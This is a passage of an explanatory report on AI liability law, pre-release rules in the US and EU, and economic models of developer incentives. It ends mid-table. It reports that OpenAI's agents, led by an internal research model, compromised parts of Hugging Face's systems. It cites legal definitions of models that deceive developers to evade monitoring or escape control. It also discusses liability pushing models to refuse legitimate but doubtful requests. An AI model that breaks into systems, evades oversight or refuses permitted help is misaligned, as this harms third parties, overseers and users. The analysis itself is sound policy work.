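# How liability and pre-release accountability rules affect what AI developers build and release

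## The rules and the decisions they are meant to influence

AI developers can face two kinds of legal pressure over the harm their models do. The first is liability, the threat that a court will order the developer to pay if someone is harmed and sues. The second is pre-release accountability, meaning duties a developer must meet before it releases a model, such as testing it, publishing a safety plan, letting an outside auditor examine it or obtaining government clearance. These duties apply whether or not anyone is ever harmed.

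Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the few companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them) that train the most capable general-purpose models. These models answer medical questions, write software and, when they run as "agents", carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a company to get a regulator's approval before releasing such a model, but both have rules in force and more on the way.

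### A lawsuit over one bad answer

Suppose a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back, and the chatbot answers that he can. The combination raises the risk of internal bleeding, and a week later he is in hospital. If he sues the developer, he is making a tort claim. Tort liability is the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed, and it is enforced through private lawsuits.

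The ordinary tort claim is negligence, which makes a defendant liable only for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Suppose a man bleeds after taking ibuprofen on a model's advice. He must prove four things, each to the standard of "more likely than not". First, he must show that the developer owed him a duty of care, which is usually easy for the user of a product but harder for a stranger, such as a firm whose network the model attacked while working for somebody else. Second, he must show that the developer breached that duty by doing less than a reasonably careful company would have done, perhaps by never testing the model on common drug interactions. Third, he must show causation, meaning that he would not have bled but for the answer and that bleeding was a foreseeable result of the carelessness. The claim fails here if his doctor had already warned him off ibuprofen and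 he was going to take it anyway. Fourth, he must show damages, a loss that a court can put into money, such as hospital bills, lost wages and pain. If the tablets had done him no harm, he would have no claim, however reckless the developer had been.

Proving breach tends to be the expensive step. The evidence of what the developer tested and knew is in its own files, and the man's lawyers can get it only through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents.

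Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, so the injured person does not have to prove negligence. American courts apply this rule to a few activities, such as blasting and keeping wild animals, and AI development is not one of them.

Products liability lies somewhere between. It holds sellers liable for harm caused by defects in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. A manufacturing defect means this copy departed from the intended design, for example because a fault sent the man's question to a corrupted version of the model, and the seller is strictly liable for it. A design defect means the whole product line is too dangerous, and in many states he would have to point to a reasonable alternative design, such as a filter that catches questions about drug interactions. A warning defect means the company failed to tell users about a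 risk it should have known about. Design and warning claims are close to negligence because they depend on what was reasonable.

A product liability claim over a chatbot depends on the chatbot being a product, but American law has long hesitated to treat software as one because it can also resemble a service or speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product claim against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, but the question remains open in most courts. If a plaintiff wins, the court may add punitive damages, which are money beyond the plaintiff's loss, meant to punish and deter.

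Contracts make it harder to say who pays. If the man had reached the model through a pharmacy's website, the pharmacy would probably have accepted the developer's terms. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes one large provider's terms that make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause allocates the cost between the pharmacy and the developer, but it does not bind the man, who never agreed to it.

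### What a developer decides

A rule affects safety only if it changes what a developer does. Well before release, the developer decides how large a model to train, what data to use, and which abilities to give it, such as skill at finding flaws in software. It also decides how much to test the model, whether outsiders take part in the testing, and how long to delay release while staff fix the problems that tests find.

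A developer also decides on internal deployment, meaning its own use of a model it has not released. Companies often use a new model internally first, to write code and run experiments, and harm can start there. According to Dickinson Wright's account of the incidents of 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that the main driver was an internal-only research model. A rule that takes effect at release does not apply to such a model. Tort law does not depend on release, so a suit would raise the usual questions of duty, breach, causation and loss.

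A developer chooses when and in what form to release a model. It can offer the model through a chat window with filters, sell access to businesses, restrict it to approved customers, or publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model, after which it cannot recall the model. It also decides what to disclose about test results, incidents and known weaknesses. A company that fears lawsuits has reasons both to disclose a weakness and to keep it private, because publishing it helps customers protect themselves but also gives a future plaintiff proof that the developer knew.

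### State law: California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as the first training run. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, are *large* frontier developers and have heavier duties.

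SB 53 does not cover harm to one person, such as the man with the bleeding. It deals with "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or the equivalent of a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

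A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The Legislature did not set the thresholds or safeguards itself, so a company can lawfully publish a lax framework, but it breaks the law if it publishes a strict one and ignores it.

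The company must also publish a report when or before it releases a new frontier model. The report summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators (outside bodies that test or audit models and safety practices) took part. There is no waiting period between publication and release. The company also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public does not see these summaries.

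Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only when it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if the deception happens outside a test built to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

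The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. It applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that skips its lighter reporting duties faces no fine under this chapter. The ceiling was originally $10 million, and a California Assembly analysis lists the $1 million figure among the late changes to the bill. For a company at the revenue threshold, the maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. SB 53's duties add to existing ones and limit no existing right or remedy, so anyone who could sue in tort before can still do so.

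SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations may already miss many of the models that legislators had in mind. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published data on the company's training runs in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post from the next day, points out that most of Anthropic's models released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning. A reply in the thread notes that the very largest could still exceed that figure. Anthropic remains a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but SB 53 requires no transparency report for a model below it unless that model derives from a larger one. California's Department of Technology must send the Legislature recommendations on these definitions by 1 January 2027.

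Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws on 9 September 2026, both about auditors. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to work out how to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. An early draft from 2025 included a safe harbour, which would have given developers some protection from liability in injury suits if they passed such an audit. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no safe harbour. In a suit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can show it to a jury as evidence of care, but the jury can disbelieve it. Failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself create liability. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial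 Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary, so no one has to buy an audit.

The companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered" audit. SB 813 defines this as an audit that checks the controls a system needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they audit it, or take on an audit where a financial or business tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They can lose their registration for a breach. California will have these rules some years before it has any general duty to hire an auditor.

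New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to SB 53. Like SB 53, it relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. It is stricter in places, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and setting penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As with SB 53, the attorney general enforces the act. It gives injured people no right to sue.

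### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

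These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reported; models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It does not approve models before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so the Act constrains internal deployment less than release.

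An amending regulation, the "AI Omnibus", came into force on 27 July 2026. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, it delayed duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices to August 2028. The dates for duties on general-purpose models did not change. The regulation also gave the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of certain systems built on these models, with powers to inspect, compel information and charge penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for as long as an infringement continues.

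Europe's liability rules change in the same season. The revised Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which American courts still dispute. If the man with the bleeding lived in Lyon, he would have to prove a defect, his injury and the link between them, but not that the developer was careless. A court could order the developer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the developer refused. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, the court could presume the defect or the causal link once he showed that it was likely. The developer also remains liable for defects introduced by updates it controls. Only individuals can claim, and not for damage to property they use exclusively for work, so a company whose servers an AI agent had broken into would have to sue under a different law.

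The directive binds governments, which must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market after that date, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. A claimant's rights depend on the national statute, so if a government legislates late, its courts continue to apply the old statute in the meantime.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress has passed nothing comparable. In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord with President Donald Trump, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and largely about measures such as internal and external safety audits. The administration has been more open to lawsuits than to regulators. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported in October that the administration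 had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

Several bills would widen the right to sue. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would class AI systems as products, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Hawley compares this to parents' existing right to sue the maker of a defective toy car. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The bill was still a draft when Grande (2026) covered it on 7 October in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the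 main federal anti-hacking statute, to people who build and run agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

Other proposals would let the government stop a model. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June 2026, and it has eleven co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would also require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have negotiated over a duty of care for developers. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) summarised the terms before any text was public. Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which would follow a framework that covers only developers of very large models whose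 annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

| Proposal | Who could sue or block | On what ground | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | People whom an AI system harms | Products liability, under a new federal claim | Senate Judiciary Committee |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Third parties whom an AI agent harms | Harm from the agent, hacking included | Wu; Crowell & Moring |
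| AI Agent Accountability Act | US and state attorneys general could sue to block; developers and operators would also face civil and criminal liability | Hacking: an operator knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage, or a developer with reason to know of the danger lacks reasonable safeguards | MeriTalk |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | "Imminent catastrophic risk" from development, release or internal use | Crowell & Moring |
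| Senate duty-of-care draft | The federal government; the company could challenge the decision in court | A model judged unsafe, under a duty to design against catastrophic risk | Stan |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department, by asking a federal judge in Washington | Foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | Baker Botts |

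The three blocking powers differ most in who has to go to court. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary makes a finding and issues the order. The Senate draft also lets the government act first and leaves the company to challenge the decision. Anthropic's version would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before blocking a model, and would bar every other federal agency from suspending one. The Senate negotiators also discussed a weaker power that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

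The AI Agent Accountability Act would hold a developer to a standard close to negligence, since liability would depend on what the developer had reason to know and whether its safeguards were reasonable. A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 goes further. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) reports that the draft would expose developers to negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, and would void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability.

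None of these has become law. The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and in November the Democrats won both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may move it without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary by Tech Trenches. Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days.

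On 4 December AP found no clear consensus on which ideas would reach a final bill, or on whether federal law should override state law. Any of these bills that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

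## What economic theory predicts for a single developer

Economists treat accident law as a way of putting a price on harm. A company that expects to pay for the damage it does will compare that bill with the cost of prevention, and economists use this comparison to predict what the company will do. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) surveys the standard model, in which one firm decides how much to spend on preventing one possible accident.

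Call the firm's spending on care x. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each further dollar buys a smaller reduction. If the accident happens, it does harm worth H to other people. The total cost to society is

x + p(x)H

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability). The best level of care, x*, makes this sum as small as possible. It lies where one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm, or in symbols −p′(x)H = 1.

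With no liability, the firm pays only for its spending on care, x, so it spends nothing. The expected harm is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. Under strict liability, the firm also pays H if the accident happens. Its expected cost then equals the total expected cost to society, so it chooses x* out of self-interest, and the court only needs to measure the harm.

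Negligence is harder for a court to apply, because the court must work out x* and find out what the firm spent. If it gets both right, a firm that spent less than x* pays H, and a firm that spent x* or more pays nothing. The firm therefore chooses x* again, since spending more gives it no further protection. In this simple setting both rules make the firm equally careful, but the firm bears the losses from the remaining accidents under strict liability, while the victims bear them under negligence.

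### A worked example

Suppose a developer can earn $80 million by releasing a model, before paying for testing or damages. Someone might use the model for a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage to strangers. The chance of this is 5% if the developer releases the model straight away, and 2% if it first spends $20 million on testing and repairs. These figures are invented, and no real developer knows its odds so exactly.

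Testing benefits society because it costs $20 million and cuts expected harm from $100 million to $40 million. Subtracting the cost of testing and the remaining expected harm from the $80 million gain from release leaves society $20 million better off. An untested release leaves it $20 million worse off. The table gives the developer's expected profit from each choice.

| Rule | Release untested | Test, then release | What the developer does |
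|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $80m | $60m | Releases untested |
| Strict liability, developer always pays in full | −$20m | $20m | Tests and releases |
| Negligence, developer always pays in full if careless | −$20m | $60m | Tests and releases |
| Strict liability, developer pays in one case out of four or has only $500m | $55m | $50m | Releases untested |
| Negligence, same shortfall | $55m | $60m | Tests and releases |

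The attack in this example hurts strangers. If it hurt only the developer's customers, and they could see whether the developer had tested, they would pay $60 million less for the untested model and the developer would test even without liability. Customers who know only how risky models are on average would not pay more for a tested model, so the developer would again need liability as a reason to test. Shavell shows that strict liability does better than negligence when customers underestimate the average risk, because the damages then raise the price and customers buy less.

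### When the developer expects to pay only part of the bill

A developer can do harm and not pay for it. Victims may not know which model hurt them, or may decide that a lawsuit costs too much. A developer that loses in court may also have less money than it owes. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts both possibilities into the firm's calculation, which becomes

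x + p(x) · q · min{H, y}

Here q is the chance that the firm has to pay, y is the value of its assets, and min{H, y} is the smaller of the harm and the assets.

If the developer expects to pay for the $2 billion harm in only one case out of four, its expected bill when the harm occurs is $500 million. Testing lowers the chance of the harm by three percentage points, which saves the developer $15 million on average. Testing costs $20 million, so under strict liability the developer skips it. A developer that is sure to lose in court but has only $500 million makes the same calculation, because it cannot pay more than it has. Economists use the term "judgment-proof problem" for the weak deterrence of firms that could not pay for the harm they might cause.

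The developer still tests under a negligence rule in this example. Testing reduces the chance of owing damages under strict liability, but under negligence it eliminates that chance. An untested release carries a 5% chance of owing $500 million, or $25 million on average, and the developer can avoid this liability by spending $20 million on testing.

In this example, neither rule leads a developer to test if its expected payment when harm occurs, q · min{H, y}, is too low. Under strict liability, testing is worthwhile only if 3% of that payment exceeds the $20 million cost of testing, so the payment must be above about $667 million, a third of the harm. Under negligence, 5% of it must exceed $20 million, so it must be above $400 million. A developer that has only $500 million and expects to pay one time in four has an expected payment of $125 million, so it will not test under either rule.

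Sharing the damages has a similar effect. If a court applying strict liability splits the $2 billion between the developer and the business that built a service on its model, a developer whose share is less than a third will not test. Shavell finds that negligence works better when several defendants act independently, because if the others take proper care, one that does not is liable for all the damages.

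The gap between the rules widens when harms are very large. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than a trillion dollars that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of a trillion dollars of damage, and the other carries a 1% risk of five trillion but earns higher profits. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, it has a reason to choose the less destructive release, since a jury might then find that it took reasonable care. He adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers can argue that good safety practice offers some protection from ruin, but they can't make this argument under strict liability.

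Another of his examples shows how far this protection goes. A developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. The comprehensive programme is best for society because it cuts the expected harm to $200 million, from $2 billion under the basic one. If a court demands it, the developer can comply for $200 million, or spend $10 million on the basic programme and accept a 1% chance of losing its $5 billion, for a total expected cost of $60 million. It will run the basic programme. If the court demanded only the advanced programme, the developer would comply, because $50 million is less than $60 million. So even a well-informed court may get more safety by asking for less than the ideal.

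There are several remedies for the judgment-proof problem, and Shavell finds a drawback in most of them:

- The law can require a minimum level of assets, but this keeps out some small firms whose work is worth more than the risk it creates.
- It can make someone richer liable as well, such as a parent company or a lender, who will then watch the firm or withhold money. This means more defendants and more litigation.
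- It can make firms buy insurance. A developer with $500 million will not choose to insure a $2 billion risk. After testing, the fair premium would be $40 million, against an expected loss of its own of only $10 million. If the law forces it to buy the policy, the insurer must be able to see whether the developer tested and charge $100 million if it did not. An insurer that charges everyone the same removes the reason to test.
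- It can tax the risk in advance. The developer cannot pay $2 billion after a disaster, but it can pay $100 million before an untested release or $40 million before a tested one, and it would test. For this the government must know the odds.
- It can threaten the people responsible with prison, which may deter a person whom the loss of the firm's assets would not.

The remaining option is direct regulation. A law that requires the $20 million of testing works no matter how little money the developer has, as long as someone enforces it.

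### When the court gets it wrong

Negligence works in the example only because the court knows that the testing was worth doing and can see whether the developer did it. If judges look to industry custom and nobody in the industry tests, they may find an untested release reasonable, and the developer will save its $20 million.

Courts can also wrongly find a careful company negligent. Suppose the developer that expects to pay in one case out of four has tested, but a court hearing such a case would still find it careless half the time. Testing then costs $20 million plus an expected $5 million in undeserved damages. That equals the $25 million the developer would expect to pay without testing, so the negligence rule no longer gives it a financial reason to test.

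With smaller errors or a larger bill, the effect reverses. Shavell explains that, to leave a margin for the court's mistakes, a firm may take more care than is worthwhile. Suppose the developer has tested, would always have to pay if found liable, and still faces a 50% chance of a wrong verdict if the attack happens. Its expected damages are $20 million. It would spend $10 million on paperwork that removed that chance but made the model no safer. Strict liability avoids this waste because the court does not ask how careful the developer was.

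### Whether to release at all

So far we have assumed that the developer releases the model. The developer's care level is how much it spends on making a release safer. Its activity level is whether it releases models and how many. Strict liability and negligence affect activity level differently, even when everyone pays the full damages they owe. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) developed this point.

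Suppose the release earns only $30 million. Testing costs $20 million and leaves $40 million in expected harm, so releasing the tested model would cost society a net $30 million. Under strict liability, the developer would bear both costs, so it doesn't release the model. Under negligence, testing meets the court's standard of care, so the developer owes nothing if an attack happens anyway. It tests the model and releases it for a profit of $10 million. The remaining 2% risk falls on other people, so the developer has no reason to count it when deciding whether to release.

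This advantage of strict liability disappears when the developer expects to pay only a quarter of the time. Under strict liability, its most profitable choice is then to release the model untested, which earns it $5 million and leaves society with a loss of $70 million. Under negligence, it still tests and releases the model, and society loses $30 million. The activity-level argument for strict liability therefore holds only where developers can expect to pay for most of the harm they cause.

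It also depends on what a court will count as carelessness. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for frontier AI, argues that a developer is not negligent if it took every known precaution against a danger nobody could prevent. Ramakrishnan disagrees, because a court can find that releasing so dangerous a model was itself careless. Judges have already accepted that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. In the example, a court that took this view would compare the developer's $30 million with $60 million of testing costs and expected harm, and would find the release negligent. In practice, the difficulty would mostly be the 2% remaining risk, which the court would have to estimate from the evidence of each side's experts, whereas the earnings are in the company's accounts. Shavell doubts that courts can judge activity levels,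 such as how many miles a person ought to drive, but a single decision to release a model is much easier to examine than a year of driving.

Now suppose that the same release also brings $50 million of benefits to people who do not pay the developer, for example because hospitals share software the model writes with other hospitals. Society gains $20 million from a tested release, since total benefits are $80 million and costs are $60 million. The developer would release the model under negligence but still not under strict liability, which makes it pay for all the harm when it receives only part of the benefit. With these figures, strict liability leads to the better decision for society when the outside benefit is below $30 million, and negligence does when it is above, but neither rule takes the size of that benefit into account.

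In a 2018 article that Ramakrishnan quotes, Shavell proposes solving this problem by keeping strict liability and subsidising activities that benefit outsiders. A $50 million grant would lead the developer to release the model after all. But Ramakrishnan objects that a developer also makes thousands of smaller decisions about what its model will do. If it must pay whenever someone misuses code the model wrote, it will train the model to refuse doubtful requests, many of which come from people with good reasons. A grant for releasing the model would not change that, because the developer keeps the money whether or not the model refuses. Only a subsidy tied to particular answers would help, and he doubts a legislature could design one. His objection is strongest for general-purpose models, whose uses are hard to list in advance.

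### Raising the award: the punitive multiplier

If the trouble is that the developer often escapes payment, a court can make it pay more when it does not escape. Let D be the award. The developer's expected payment is p(x) · q · D, and society wants this to equal the expected harm, p(x)H. Setting the two equal and cancelling p(x) gives

D = H/q

so the court should multiply the harm by 1/q. With a one-in-four chance of paying, the multiplier is 4, and the award is $8 billion: $2 billion in compensation and $6 billion in punitive damages. The developer's expected payment goes back to $100 million without testing and $40 million with it, and it tests.

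This reason for punitive damages differs from the one juries usually hear, which is how badly the defendant behaved. On the economic view, a company should pay a multiple of the harm if it hides its conduct, but not if it does harm in plain sight, however serious the harm. Shavell contrasts dumping toxic waste at night with causing harm in a noticeable way.

The multiplier adds no deterrence when a developer could not pay even the unmultiplied damages. A developer with $500 million loses the same amount whether the award is $2 billion or $8 billion. For the same reason, the multiplier adds no deterrence against disasters so large that no company could cover the damages. Weil has proposed a different use of punitive damages for such risks.

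A court must also know q to choose the right multiplier. Suppose the true chance of paying is one in two but the court multiplies damages by 4. A careful developer's expected damages double to $80 million and its total cost rises to $100 million, so it abandons the $80 million release that was worth making. Under negligence, this danger is smaller if courts recognise careful developers. If they sometimes fail to, larger awards add to the excessive precautions that wrong verdicts already cause.

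The formula also treats q as fixed, but a company can change it. If a developer that has tested could halve its chance of paying by keeping poor records, it would save $5 million in expected damages when the award is $2 billion and $20 million when it is $8 billion. A court that sets the multiplier for the average developer therefore makes concealment more profitable, unless it can recognise concealment and raise the award further in those cases.

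### Liability or regulation

Pre-release rules avoid some of these problems but create others. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) compares liability with safety regulation and identifies four factors that determine which is preferable: who knows more about the risk, whether firms can pay for the harm, whether they might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

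Liability has the advantage on knowledge when the firm understands its own risks better than an official could. A law that makes every developer buy the $20 million of testing is right for the model that could do $2 billion of harm. For a model that could do only $200 million of harm, the testing would prevent just $6 million of expected harm, so the law would waste $14 million. Under strict liability, each developer would make the right choice for its own model. Regulation has the advantage when the regulator knows something the firms do not, perhaps because it sees intelligence about how attackers are using AI, or reports from every developer. Shavell's argument gives less guidance when nobody knows the risk, because liability relies on the developer's estimate and regulation relies on the government's.

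One reason to regulate firms is that some cannot pay for the harm they cause. Another is that victims may be unlikely to sue, which Shavell associates with harm that is hard to trace, slow to appear, or spread so thinly that no single victim would bother. In Shavell's example, an accident that does $100 of harm is certain unless the firm spends $1 on care, which cuts the probability to 1%. If suing costs the victim $200, nobody sues, the firm takes no care, and society loses $100. If victims were sure to sue, the firm would spend the $1, and the total expected cost, including lawsuits, would be $4.

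Traditional rules of proof give developers another way to escape liability. If criminals used one of five similar models and nobody can tell which, each developer is only 20% likely to be responsible. A court that requires "more likely than not" will hold none of them liable, however many such crimes there are. Courts have sometimes made each firm pay damages in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. This would restore the developers' incentive to take care, but the court must know the probabilities, and market share is a poor guide if some of the models are safer than others.

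Liability usually costs less to run than government review, because nobody pays for a lawsuit until there is some harm to sue over. If litigation over the $2 billion attack would cost $100 million, its expected cost after testing is $2 million per release, while the full cost of a government review is paid for every release. But lawsuits are expensive once they start. Several estimates Shavell cites put the administrative cost at a dollar or more for each dollar a victim receives.

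The conditions can point in opposite directions for the same company, which is the main reason to use both systems. Shavell works through a numerical example with many firms, each able to cause a different amount of harm between $10,000 and $100,000. The regulator knows the range but not which firm is which, so it must set one standard for all. If it relies on regulation alone, the best standard makes each firm spend $86.12 on care. This is too much for firms that could cause less than $55,000 of harm and too little for the rest. He then compares three degrees of weakness in the liability system:

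| Firm's assets | Chance of suit | Better of the two used alone | Best standard when used with liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the top two rows, combining the standard with liability is better than using either alone. The standard sets a minimum for firms that would be too careless under liability alone, and the threat of a lawsuit pushes the more dangerous firms to exceed it. Because liability makes those firms take more care, the regulator can set a lower standard and waste less of the safer firms' money. In the bottom row, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make any firm do more than the standard requires, so adding liability has no effect.

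Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) reached a similar result, starting from a different weakness in liability. Firms that are unsure what a court will count as careful may take too little care under negligence, and a regulatory minimum corrects this. In their model, too, the best minimum is lower than it would be if regulation were used alone.

Both versions of the argument assume that a firm that meets the minimum can still lose in court. If compliance ruled out liability, firms would have no reason to exceed the minimum. California's SB 53 and SB 813 are consistent with this assumption, since both leave compliant developers open to lawsuits. The safe harbour dropped from SB 813 would have weakened the incentive to exceed the minimum, which would have been a problem unless the audit standard was demanding enough on its own.

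### What has to be true for liability to work

The theory gives a liability regime credit for safer models only under certain assumptions. Each of them is a claim about developers, courts or insurers that evidence could contradict:

1. Developers can estimate before release how likely a model is to do serious harm, and know of precautions that lower the chance by enough to justify their cost.
2. Victims can trace the harm to a developer, sue and win often enough to matter. In the worked example, the developer must expect to pay for at least a third of the harm under strict liability and a fifth under negligence.
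3. Developers can pay what they owe, or have insurers who will pay and who charge less to those who take more care.
4. Under negligence, courts can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Strict liability needs them only to establish causation and value the harm.
5. The harm is one that money can measure, and it leaves courts, claimants and a solvent economy in place afterwards.
6. The bill comes soon enough to influence the decision. A developer whose investors expect 25% a year values a $2 billion payment due in five years at about $655 million, which is just below the level at which strict liability makes the testing worthwhile.
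7. The managers who approve a release weigh future damages as the company's owners would, and do not reduce the company's legal exposure by declining to look for dangers.
8. A developer's profit from a release does not depend on beating its rivals to it. The worked example fixes that profit at $80 million whether the developer stops to test or not.
9. Benefits to outsiders are small compared with the harm that remains after precautions, or the government pays for them in some other way. Strict liability needs this assumption much more than negligence does.

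## Models of developers in competition

The accident model of a single firm leaves out two facts about the AI industry. Developers sell access to companies that adapt their models for hospitals, banks or travel agents, so a safety rule can apply to the developer, the adapting company or both. Developers also compete with one another, and one that stops to test may lose customers to one that does not. Researchers have modelled both situations, and in some of their models a rule meant to improve safety makes products less safe.

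### How a weak minimum can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe a game between a developer, which builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which turns it into a product. The game runs in this order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer's model, the specialist's product, or both.
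2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model and chooses how safe to make it.
4. The specialist can make it safer still before selling it. If either company pulls out, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number and customers pay for it, so revenue equals the product's final safety level. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose they split revenue equally, the developer adds a, and the specialist adds b. Their profits are

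developer: ½(a + b) − a²

specialist: ½(a + b) − b²

Each company adds safety until another unit would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. This happens at 0.25, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. The table shows the results of the same formulas when the regulator sets a minimum and the split stays at one half.

| Minimum | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
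|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or 0.30 on the specialist | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
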